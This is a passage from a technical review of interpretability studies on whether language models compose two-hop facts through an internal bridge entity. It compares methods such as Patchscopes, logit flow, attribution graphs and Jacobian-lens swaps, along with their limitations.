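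The high transfer rates also need careful interpretation. Each of the three signs raises the total, but only two of them involve the bridge entity. Attention knockout shows that the answer depends on something at "Imagine", which could be Lennon, the song itself or even Ono. When the model reaches that token, it has read "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", so it could in principle have worked out the whole answer there. None of the three searches that Biran and colleagues report is for the answer at "Imagine". Seven layers is also a wide window for this purpose, because in Llama 3 8B the average first appearances of the bridge entity and the answer are fewer than five layers apart.

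### The order at the last token

If the model moves Lennon to "is" and then looks up his spouse there, Lennon should appear at "is" before Ono does. In Llama 2 7B and the two Pythia models, the bridge appears before the answer, by one to three layers on average. In the other three models, the answer appears first on average, by about one layer in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B and by more than four in Llama 3 70B.

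These averages do not prove that the order is reversed on any particular question. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at "is" in 37% of cases and the answer in 74%, so the two averages cover different sets of questions. Settling the order would require comparing the layers where the bridge entity and the answer appear within each question, and counting how often the bridge entity comes first.

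The staged account could also be right even if the bridge entity appears late or never at "is", the last token. Geva and colleagues found attention heads whose weights link a subject to its attributes. Such a head could read Lennon at "Imagine" and write Ono at "is" without Lennon first appearing there. Any copy of Lennon that appeared at "is" later would play no part in finding the answer.

This version of the account calls for comparing the layer where the bridge entity appears at "Imagine" with the layer where the answer appears at "is". The answer appears later in all six models, by 4 to 9 layers on average. But a direct link would produce much the same pattern, because Ono's name would still have to reach "is" through attention.

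After these objections, the evidence supports only part of a two-step pathway. In many correct cases, the early hidden states at the end of the description carry information from which a model can produce the bridge entity. The final answer depends on information from that position and becomes decodable some layers later at the end of the prompt. The experiments do not establish that the model uses the bridge entity to reach the answer. Biran and colleagues expect that other pathways exist, and they leave open how the relations enter the computation. *Layer-Order Inversion*, a 2026 study that also includes three- and four-hop questions, examines whether models follow this order at all.

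### Logit flow and the order of the words

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, object to the wording of these prompts. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before the song, so the model has all the information it needs at "Imagine". They argue that the flow of information from there to the end is therefore unsurprising. They reversed the order, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", whose answer is Leopold. With this wording, the model cannot identify the bridge entity, Maria Anna Mozart, before it processes "mother".

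To trace the computation they used a method of their own, logit flow, which does not involve Patchscopes. It splits the output of each sublayer into the contributions of single neurons. If a neuron adds the vector v to the hidden state h, its importance for the predicted word s is

Imp(v) = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

where p is the probability that the logit lens assigns. This picks out neurons in deep layers that raise the score of s directly. Neurons in shallow layers rarely do so, but they can activate deeper neurons that do. The researchers therefore took the 300 most important attention neurons and calculated how strongly each earlier MLP neuron activates them. Adding up these values by layer and token gives a map of where the prediction comes from.

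They took their questions from the dataset of Biran and colleagues, applied the same kind of shortcut filter, and removed rare question types and overused answers. This left 889 questions of 26 types, for which Llama 2 7B answered the first hop, the second hop and the two-hop question correctly. In one-hop prompts such as "Mozart's mother is", logit flow showed four stages:

1. At the name, MLP neurons in lower layers add features of Mozart to the hidden state.
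2. Also at the name, attention neurons extract attributes associated with him, including both Maria and Leopold.
3. At "mother" and at the last token, MLP neurons in deeper layers work on these features together with the relation.
4. At the same two tokens, attention and MLP neurons raise the score of Maria.

The architecture partly explains the division between name and relation. The hidden states at "Mozart" are identical in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is" because the relation comes later in the prompt, so they cannot favour whichever parent the prompt asks for. The researchers confirmed that the scores of the right and wrong parent did not separate at the name. At the relation and the last token, the gap began to grow only after the attributes had been extracted. Logit flow showed the same four stages in second-hop prompts, such as "Maria Anna Mozart's spouse is".

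So a single hop can use both lower and deeper layers. With the possessive wording, the first hop cannot run only in the lower layers and leave the upper ones for the second, because identifying the mother requires deeper layers at the word "mother". This is consistent with the early bridge entities that Biran and colleagues found. In their prompts the relation comes before the source entity, so a network can combine the two as soon as it reaches the song title. The layer at which a bridge entity appears therefore depends on the wording of the question as well as on the model.

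Logit flow offers less direct evidence about two-hop prompts. In the 889 that the model answered correctly, attention neurons at the relation tokens contributed much less to the prediction than they did in one-hop prompts. Yu and colleagues suspected that entities from intermediate steps compete with the answer. In a test on questions about people, when the model answered incorrectly, it usually gave the bridge entity instead. This suggests that the model retrieves the bridge entity, though the evidence comes from questions it got wrong.

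The Mozart example shows how hard it is to identify the route in the correct cases. His mother's spouse, Leopold, was also his father. By the second stage of their account, the hidden state at "Mozart" already contains Leopold as well as Maria, so the network could reach the right answer by strengthening Leopold without using Maria. The shortcut filter would not catch this, because the prompt without "mother", "Mozart's spouse is", leads to his wife Constanze. Logit flow would identify the neurons that raised Leopold's score whether or not the network used Maria.

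## Replacing the bridge entity to see whether the answer follows

Researchers can test whether a network uses its representation of John Lennon to answer the Imagine prompt by replacing that representation with one of Dolly Parton. If the network performs the second hop, its answer should change from Yoko Ono to Carl Dean.

Replacing the bridge entity is more informative than deleting it, because deletion can ruin an answer just by damaging the hidden state. Such damage would hardly ever produce the answer that fits the new entity, such as "Carl Dean". The replacement must not already contain that answer, though, or the output can change without a second hop.

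### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, replaced the bridge entity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the bridge entity is Texas.

The researchers first had to find the model's internal representation of Texas. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP sublayers using 30 million features. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to one recognisable concept. Each feature takes its input from the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

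From these features they built an attribution graph, a map of how the prompt leads to the answer:

1. They ran the prompt with the features in place of the MLPs. They kept the attention patterns of the original model and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
2. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The features are the nodes of the graph and the contributions are its edges.
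3. They removed nodes and edges that contributed little to the answer.
4. They looked at texts that activate each remaining feature and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut both operate on this prompt.

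The graph describes the substitute network, so its predictions were tested in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals, but suppressing the "capital" features hardly changed the Texas features.

To identify the features for California, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, but some that were not US states needed stronger activation.

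### How a direct route affects the test

When two routes support the same answer, a swap can succeed or fail whichever route contributed more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Texas features add 4 points to Austin's score and the direct route adds 3. Replacing Texas with California removes the 4 points from Austin and gives 4 to Sacramento, which then outscores Austin 4 to 3. The answer changes even though the direct route supplied nearly half of Austin's original score. If the direct route had added 5 points, Austin would still have outscored Sacramento 5 to 4, and the swap would have failed even though the Texas features supplied 4 of Austin's original 9 points.

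The strength of the intervention also matters. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which lowers Austin's score more than removing the Texas features would.

The direct route may be partly an artefact of the method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a toy network with hand-set weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps. The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second layer combines them. A transcoder trained on this network reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features wrote the final result directly, so the graph would show a one-step circuit where the network has two steps.

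The training objective encourages this because it penalises every active feature but adds little or no penalty when an already active feature also writes to later layers. The same work found signs of the problem in Google's Gemma 2 2B, where nearly all contributions to the top output came from features in the first two layers. With transcoders that write only to their own layer, the contributions were spread roughly evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma.

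This kind of bias hides intermediate steps, but there is no reason to expect it to produce false ones. It therefore gives little reason to doubt the Texas features, especially since the swap worked in the real model. The direct route from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because it could be a two-step path that the transcoder has collapsed into one. Neither the suppression tests nor the swap isolates that route.

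Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they do not explain why the last token attends to particular earlier ones. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

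### Swapping words with the Jacobian lens

The Dallas experiment shows that a model can take the two-step route, but not how often it does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran swaps on 50 two-hop prompts in three later Claude models. They used a new method, the Jacobian lens, which finds representations that the model is ready to put into words.

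The lens measures how a small change to a hidden state affects what the model will write, at that position or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed an average matrix of derivatives:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, ℓ)

The average covers a thousand prompts, all positions t in them and all positions t′ from t onwards. In a single prompt, the derivative would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use it makes of that word there. Averaging is meant to isolate the general tendency. To read a hidden state h, the researchers compute

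p = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

where U and norm are the model's own output matrix and rescaling, as in the logit lens. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) changes nothing. The Jacobian lens corrects for differences in format between the middle layers and the last one.

The lens also gives each word in the vocabulary a direction v in the hidden state, which makes swaps possible. To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers put the two directions into a matrix V and computed

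c = V⁺ · h

h′ = h + V · (c′ − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c contains the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in h, and c′ contains the same two numbers in reverse order. If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", h′ contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything in h outside these two directions stays the same. The researchers made the swap at every token position.

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

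For the 50 prompts, each replacement was chosen at random from the same category as the true bridge entity. The model's top answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Some of the failures may be due to the lens, which, like the logit lens, handles only single tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the example of "photo", which could stand for "photoperiodism" or another word.

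The Jacobian lens gives useful readings between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers, which would be about layers 12 to 29 in a 32-layer model. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers show the next word the model will write. In models of about that size, Biran and colleagues first found the bridge entity between layers 5 and 9, on average, so the lens can't confirm those early appearances. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that earlier layers may contain relevant representations that their lens fails to detect.

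In an arithmetic example, results appeared in order within the readable range. Opus 4.5 received "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. In the readings, 21 reached the top first, around 71% of the way through the layers, followed by 42 about eight percentage points later and then 49. Activation patching showed that the answer depended on these values at the same depths. This is strong evidence of staged computation on that prompt, though the later steps are calculations and may work differently from recalling a fact about an entity.

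### Does the replacement already contain the answer?

The direction for "spider" might partly encode "8", since the two often occur together. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also insert some of "6", and the output could change without the model performing a second hop.

Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers themselves, such as 8 for 6, over the same ranges of layers. If the bridge swap worked only through a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median. This suggests the model uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer.

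*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested, considers a related explanation. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a network might activate a general direction for French things and, in parallel, a direction for capital cities. Together these could produce Paris without France serving as an intermediate step. The reviewer thinks the difference in depth counts against this explanation. But in a reproduction on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer and swapping the bridge entity worked about equally well on some prompts, so the parallel explanation remains possible for those prompts.

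Gurnee and colleagues also built representations of the bridge entity without the lens. For a bridge such as China, they averaged hidden states over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it. Because the questions differ, this average should contain less of any one answer. They then subtracted the average for all bridge entities.

They split each average into a part that lens directions can express and a remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 prompts. The lens part contained only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the lens part at its original values throughout the run, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore come from later layers restoring the new bridge entity in the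 form that the lens detects.

As a further check, the researchers replaced France with China inside the model on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". A replacement that contained only "Beijing" could not explain all three answers. Across 16 types of question, 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Because these prompts name the entity, they test whether later layers can use it but not whether the model can identify it.

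In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built small networks in which one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. When the network is asked where the football is, the second module might receive the holder's name and look up that person's location, or it might receive a finished answer and pass it on. He and Wu designed a swap that gives a different result in each case.

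In one run of a test by He and Wu, Jeff holds the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. They replace the first module's message with the one from another run, in which Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module ignores the message, the output is "room". If it passes on a finished answer, the output is "kitchen". If it looks up Bill in its own records, the output is "hospital". The test identified the right mechanism in all 4,096 cases on networks built to work in a known way. It also distinguished a trained model that passed on answers from one that looked them up, although the two had the same results on accuracy, deletion and an ordinary swap.

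The Dallas swap has the weakness that He and Wu describe. Sacramento is the answer to the Oakland prompt as well as the capital of California, so the features taken from that prompt could have encoded the answer and not just the state. The researchers chose features that represent California, which makes this less likely. A stricter test would take the California features from a prompt about the governor of the state containing Oakland. If the Dallas prompt still produced "Sacramento", the model must have looked up the capital itself.

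### Suppressing the representations

Gurnee and colleagues also removed these representations. At each position in a range of layers, they found the ten most active lens directions and deleted them from the hidden state. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely output words, to avoid blocking the answer itself. When they deleted directions across the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Its performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions was almost unaffected.

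Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because the written reasoning contained the intermediate results.

The loss of two-hop accuracy may not be due to removing the bridge entity alone, because the ten deleted directions could also encode the relation, such as "legs", or other information about the question. Performance on trivia questions from TriviaQA also fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, so the deletion harmed the recall of facts as well as their combination. The near-zero two-hop score doesn't rule out direct routes in the intact model, since the deletion may have damaged those too.

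### Replications on open models

In July 2026, an independent researcher repeated the readings and swaps on five small open models, using 90 two-hop questions. The table gives the raw counts, and its last three columns cover only the questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Correct answers | Bridge readable | New answer ranked first | New answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7 of 90 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
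| GPT-2, 355 million | 15 of 90 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 8 of 90 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 28 of 90 | 14 of 28 | 11 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Qwen3 Base, 1.7 billion | 37 of 90 | 26 of 37 | 18 of 37 | 27 of 37 |

Together, the Qwen models followed the swap on 32 of 73 questions and the GPT-2 models on none of 22. The base model, which had no instruction training, had the highest rate, so this behaviour does not depend on such training. The samples are small, and no question was answered correctly by all five models, so the rates are not directly comparable.

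In GPT-2, a researcher can decode the bridge entity, but replacing it has no visible effect on the answer. GPT-2 may have answered those questions through direct links or lucky guesses, or the lens may have failed to find the directions that GPT-2 uses. Hidden states in the Qwen models varied about twice as much along the lens's main directions as chance would predict, while those in GPT-2 varied no more than chance would predict. A swap along the wrong directions would leave the answer unchanged even if the model used the bridge entity. *J-Lens*, a separate test on GPT-2, also reports a failed replication.

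The result also depends on the swap's settings. According to Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online tool for open models, swaps in smaller models are easy to overdo and work better over fewer layers.

Results on other models are more favourable. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a successful replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) extends the method to Ouro and Huginn, which pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. A lens fitted to Ouro's final output showed only punctuation in the early passes. With lenses fitted to nearer points in the computation, interventions changed the models' answers as expected. The first lens had missed content that was there, which is a reason for caution about the GPT-2 results.

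### From one prompt to the next

If the replacement does not already contain the answer, a successful swap shows that, on that prompt, later parts of the network can use a bridge entity to produce the matching answer, and that this route can outweigh whatever still supports the original answer. The swap does not show how the bridge entity arose, but the Dallas experiment has separate evidence on that question, because suppressing the model's representation of Dallas weakened its representation of Texas.

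Even the same model may use a different route for other prompts, especially where training text often mentions the source and answer together. Sonnet 4.5 also answered the 50 prompts almost perfectly, so they provide little evidence about the many two-hop questions that models get wrong.

The kind of bridge entity may also matter. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped named entities, countries worked most reliably and number words worked poorly. SOCRATES found a similar contrast, with high scores when the bridge entity was a country and low ones when it was a year. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether models handle numbers by another route or represent them in a form that the lens directions for number words do not match.

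## Evidence against a strict order

Some researchers treat staged composition as the general way language models combine facts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that transformers appear to carry out an internal chain of thought across their layers. One of its main examples is the pathway that Biran and colleagues traced from the bridge entity to the answer. But Biran and colleagues tested only two-hop questions. Longer chains are a harder test of strict order, because the network would have to find each bridge entity before the entity that depends on it.

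### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, and on Llama 3 8B. They used MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with up to four hops that also lists the intermediate facts. For the main analysis, they kept only the questions for which a model correctly answered both the full question and a separate question about each fact.

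They then used Patchscopes, in the same setup as Biran and colleagues, to look for every entity in the chain at the last token of the source's name and at the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer at which two of these entities first became decodable:

| Model | Hops | Correct questions | First bridge entity, at the source | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
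| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appeared more than a layer before the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. A bridge entity that first forms in a later layer than the answer cannot have produced it. At the last token, the whole chain appeared in reverse, with the answer at layer 4.24 and the third, second and first bridge entities at layers 6.08, 13.18 and 19.43.

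In the other five rows, the first bridge entity comes before the answer. Liu and colleagues state that two-hop questions show no inversion, which is true of these averages. But they also compared the two entities in individual questions in Llama 3, using only questions where they could decode both. The answer came first in 37% of 258 two-hop questions, 46% of 185 three-hop questions and 70% of 116 four-hop questions. They do not say which token positions these counts compare. The positions matter because at the last token, the answer comes before the bridge entity even in the two-hop averages (10.11 versus 11.81).

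### Noise in the early layers

These results depend on what Patchscopes finds in the first few layers, where it is least reliable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden states from shallow layers can produce random text, which often mentions countries and cities and may match an entity in the chain by chance. The Patchscopes prompt may contribute to this, since its example descriptions mention countries and nationalities.

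Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose Liu and colleagues made 96 attempts per hidden state, as Biran and colleagues did with 32-layer models, and a random continuation mentions the right country 1% of the time. The chance of at least one match is then 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or about 62%, even if the hidden state encodes nothing about that country. Common names would produce the most chance matches, so if four-hop chains end in a country more often than shorter chains do, their answers could appear early for that reason alone.

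To reduce the noise, Liu and colleagues measured how similar each generated text was to the original question and discarded the 90% with the lowest similarity. They did this once across the whole dataset and once within each question. Four-hop questions in Llama 3 still showed an inversion, but the gap fell from 1.37 layers to 0.17 with the dataset-wide filter and 0.78 with the per-question filter. The filters can also miss noise, because a random sentence about a country may closely resemble a question about a country.

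The four-hop samples are also small. GPT-J answered only 42 questions correctly, and its averages show no inversion relative to the first bridge entity. In Llama 3, the 70% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 77%, which accounts for the sample size but not for decoding errors.

### Recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues explain the early answers by extending Geva and colleagues' account of how a model retrieves a single fact. In that account, MLPs retrieve attributes of the subject, and attention in later layers extracts the requested one.

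In the extended version, shallow MLPs recall entities from anywhere in the chain, some strongly and others weakly, both at the source's name and at the end of the question. The wording of the question can therefore make the answer more likely before the network has identified every bridge entity. Liu and colleagues compare this early signal at the last token to an intuition. Deeper attention layers then select the answer from what the MLPs have recalled.

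They treat the probability of the right answer as a sum over different routes. In simplified form, for a chain from e0 to en:

P(en) = w(hops) · P(e1 | e0) · P(e2 | e1) · … · P(en | en−1) + w(direct) · P(en | direct) + other routes

w(hops) and w(direct) are the probabilities that the model uses each route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model goes hop by hop 70% of the time and each hop succeeds 80% of the time. The other 30% of the time, it uses a direct route and is right in half of those cases. On two-hop questions, the hops contribute 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.45 and the direct route contributes 0.15, or a quarter of all correct answers. On four-hop questions, the hops contribute only 0.7 × 0.8⁴ = 0.29, so the direct route's share rises to about a third. This would explain why inversion becomes more common in longer chains. But Liu and colleagues did not estimate these probabilities,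 so the equation restates their account without testing it.

Staged composition is one of the routes in this account. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies detected the most probable route and mistook it for the only one.

### The corruption experiment

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the early signal at the end of the question affects the answer. They ran each question normally, and then again with random noise added to the source's vectors. Next, they repeated the normal run with one activation replaced by its noisy counterpart, and measured the effect:

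effect = P(answer in the normal run) − P(answer with the activation replaced)

Liu and colleagues reversed the usual form of activation patching because noise at the source can disrupt the whole computation, which makes it hard to isolate what later positions contribute.

In GPT-J, replacing shallow activations at the last few tokens lowered the answer's probability more than replacing activations at the source. The effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing activations at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than replacing those at the source.

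The causal evidence comes mainly from GPT-J, while the inversion appears in Llama 3, where the answer may be decodable early without contributing much to the output. Even in GPT-J, the experiment does not show that the important signal is an early answer. The noise removes information about the source from the last tokens, and that information could include the source itself being passed to deeper layers.

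Replacing the output of deep attention layers at the last token also had clear effects, which again grew with the number of hops. The recall-and-extract account predicts this, but so does staged composition, in which attention must carry the bridge entity or the answer to the last token.

Other results in the same study suggest an order. Liu and colleagues compared hidden states at the source's name in multi-hop questions with those in the matching one-hop questions. In the lower layers, the multi-hop states were more similar to the states for early hops, and in higher layers they gradually became more similar to the states for later hops.

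### Shortcuts among the correct answers

An early answer could also come from a memorised link or a guess. Liu and colleagues required the model to know every fact in the chain, but it may still have been able to answer some questions without the bridge entities.

The accuracy figures suggest that such questions may be common. When Llama 3 8B knew every fact, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions, 41% of three-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions. The models tested in *ImplicitHop* were at most 12% accurate on questions with four or more hops. The two benchmarks use different questions, so this comparison is rough. Still, if Llama 3 8B had retrieved every entity in turn, its accuracy should have fallen between three and four hops.

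Shortcuts could also explain why inversion becomes more common in longer chains. If models rarely compose four facts successfully, a larger share of their correct four-hop answers will come from shortcuts. Liu and colleagues describe shortcuts as cases where the model uses the early signal directly to select the answer. Layer-order inversion may then reflect direct links and be weak evidence of how models compose facts.

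Khandelwal and Pavlick found more direct evidence of such links in Llama 3 3B, using questions where the model got both the individual hops and the combined answer right. When the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the logit lens showed the English antonym before the Spanish word. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens did not show the director at any layer before the year appeared.

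To measure this across all their tasks, they took the bridge entity's best rank at any layer and computed 1 ÷ rank. In 82% of examples, the bridge entity either appeared clearly, reaching the top two words (a value of at least 0.5), or showed almost no sign, never reaching the top ten (a value below 0.1).

Khandelwal and Pavlick could partly predict which tasks would lack a bridge entity. For each task, they looked for a single vector that could be added to the source's input vector to give the vector the model uses to score the answer. The better this worked, the weaker the bridge entity tended to be (r² = 0.65), which suggests that the model has learned a direct mapping for some tasks. Accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of the bridge entity (r² = 0.22), so the direct route does not seem much less reliable.

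The lens could still have missed the directors' names, although a version of Patchscopes gave similar results. Khandelwal and Pavlick also did not name the relations in the prompts, to avoid steering the model towards composition. A prompt that mentions "the director of" a film might activate the director's name more often.

### Several bridge entities at once

Shalev and colleagues question a different part of the staged account, the assumption that the network settles on one bridge entity before it makes the second hop. They tested their idea of parallel recall on Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 6,547 questions about the countries where celebrities were born, such as the country's currency or calling code.

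One study used the logit lens at each layer to score all 117 countries used as bridge entities. For each type of question, it fitted a linear regression to predict the final scores of the possible answers from the country scores. From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the country scores explained more than half of the variance in the answer scores on average. In Llama 2 13B, the share ranged from 86% for calling codes to 22% for the countries' Russian names.

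A small example shows how a process can have two stages and still handle several entities in parallel. Suppose a model has to name the currency of a person's country of birth. In the middle layers, it gives Switzerland a score of 5, France 4 and Germany 3. A linear map for "currency" then converts these invented scores into scores for the franc and the euro:

franc = 1 · 5 + 0 · 4 + 0 · 3 = 5

euro = 0 · 5 + 1 · 4 + 1 · 3 = 7

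The model answers "euro", although Switzerland was its strongest candidate country. It computes the currencies from the candidate countries, so there are two stages. But it never narrows the candidates to one country. If it had kept only Switzerland, it would have answered "franc".

The example also shows why replacing a bridge entity can fail to change the answer, even though the model computes the answer entirely from the country scores. If a researcher replaces Switzerland with Japan and gives Japan the same score of 5, the yen scores 5 and the euro still has the highest score, 7.

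In Llama 2 13B, the scores followed this two-stage order. The country scores rose in the middle layers and later fell as the answer scores rose. In the banana example, the changeover came around layer 30 of 40. The strongest countries also tended to rank in the same order as their matching answers. In Llama 3 8B, however, the rankings for countries and their capitals were almost unrelated.

Shalev and colleagues say their analysis does not establish direct causality. A model may also represent neighbouring countries similarly. If so, a hidden state that encodes only Switzerland would raise the scores for France and Germany too, making these weaker candidates a by-product of the strong one. The questions also come from the celebrity dataset of Press and colleagues, where the source and answer often appear together in public training text.

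To reduce the influence of memorised answers, Shalev and colleagues applied the regressions for real celebrities to 100 invented people. The model cannot have memorised the currency of an invented person's birthplace, and the country scores still explained more than 30% of the variance on average. But names such as "Luna Patel" might suggest a country and its currency separately, so this result does not prove that the country scores produced the answers.

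### Answers that survive removal of the first hop

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* that GPT-2 and TinyLlama can still answer some two-hop questions when the prompt omits the first hop. For example, "The official currency of the home country of Thierry Mugler is" would become "The official currency of Thierry Mugler is". Liu and colleagues cite the result as a challenge to strictly sequential accounts.

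The deletion changes only the wording of the prompt. The models still contain the fact that Mugler comes from France, and they may still use it, since an official currency belongs to a country. The shortened prompt could therefore trigger the same two hops as the full one, but a direct link from Mugler to the currency would explain the result equally well. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to remove the fact from the weights or suppress the representation of France during the run.

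Yao and colleagues illustrate the effect with one case and do not say how often it occurs. They found it much weaker in an aligned model. Biran and colleagues' shortcut filter should remove such questions, because it included a similar shortened prompt.

Yao and colleagues also compared the circuits for one-hop and two-hop questions. To find a circuit, they removed connections between the model's components one at a time and kept those whose removal clearly lowered the probability of the answer. The two-hop circuits contained 83% of the components from the first-hop circuits and 70% of those from the second-hop circuits.

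We would expect this overlap if the model reuses both facts, but it does not show which route the model used. The two-hop circuits also contained 71% of the components used for a single relation that covers both hops, such as "mother tongue" in place of "the language of the hometown". Some attention heads serve many relations, so different routes may share components.

### Which findings contradict staged composition

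The film questions are good evidence against the claim that staged composition explains every correct answer. The model gave the right birth years, but two decoding methods found little sign of the directors. The question-by-question inversions in Llama 3 are weaker evidence against that claim because of the noise in early layers. Shalev and colleagues' results conflict with the idea of a single bridge entity, but they support the order of the two stages.

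This evidence doesn't rule out staged composition as one of several routes, like the two that Lindsey and colleagues found from Dallas to Austin. Even on a question with an inversion, the network could produce a tentative answer early, at the last token position, and then compute the final answer through the bridge entity. Answers that stay the same when the prompt is shortened don't establish a second route, because the model may still retrieve the bridge entity.

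Researchers would have to intervene on both the bridge entity and the early answer to show that the staged route plays no part in an inverted question. They could replace the bridge entity wherever they can detect it and check whether the answer stays the same, then replace the early answer at the last token and check whether the output changes to match. If both happened on questions without known shortcuts, the model would be reaching the answer without first finding the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues replaced activations with noisy versions, which cannot show whether the output would follow a different bridge entity or a different early answer.

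## When the bridge is found too late: back-patching as a test

A model may store the facts that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his spouse, and still complete the two-hop prompt incorrectly. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues suggest that in many such cases the network does form a representation of Lennon, but so late that the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his spouse. For example, if a 32-layer model stored Lennon's marriage only in layer 10, it could not use a representation of him that first appeared at layer 15.

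If this is right, the bridge entity should appear in later layers when the model gets the question wrong. A researcher should also be able to correct the answer by moving the late representation of Lennon into an earlier layer.

### Timing in right and wrong answers

To check the timing, Biran and colleagues repeated their search of the hidden states on questions where a model knew both facts but failed to combine them. The table gives the average layer at which each item first appeared, with correct answers before the arrow and wrong ones after it:

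| Model (layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Transfer to "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 → 9.1 | 12.8 → 8.1 | 16.2 → 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 → 7.4 | 15.5 → 17.0 | 16.9 → 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 → 11.9 | 10.2 → 7.5 | 13.5 → 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 → 29.2 | 29.1 → 20.1 | 30.7 → 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 → 4.9 | 11.9 → 8.1 | 14.1 → 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 → 6.3 | 11.2 → 9.3 | 13.5 → 17.2 |

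Llama 3 8B fits the hypothesis best. On average, when it answers wrongly, the bridge entity appears three layers later than when it answers correctly, and information leaves "Imagine" more than four layers before the bridge entity appears there. But only four of the six models show the bridge entity later in the wrong cases, and in one of these, Llama 2 7B, the difference is 0.2 layers. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appears slightly earlier when the model answers wrongly.

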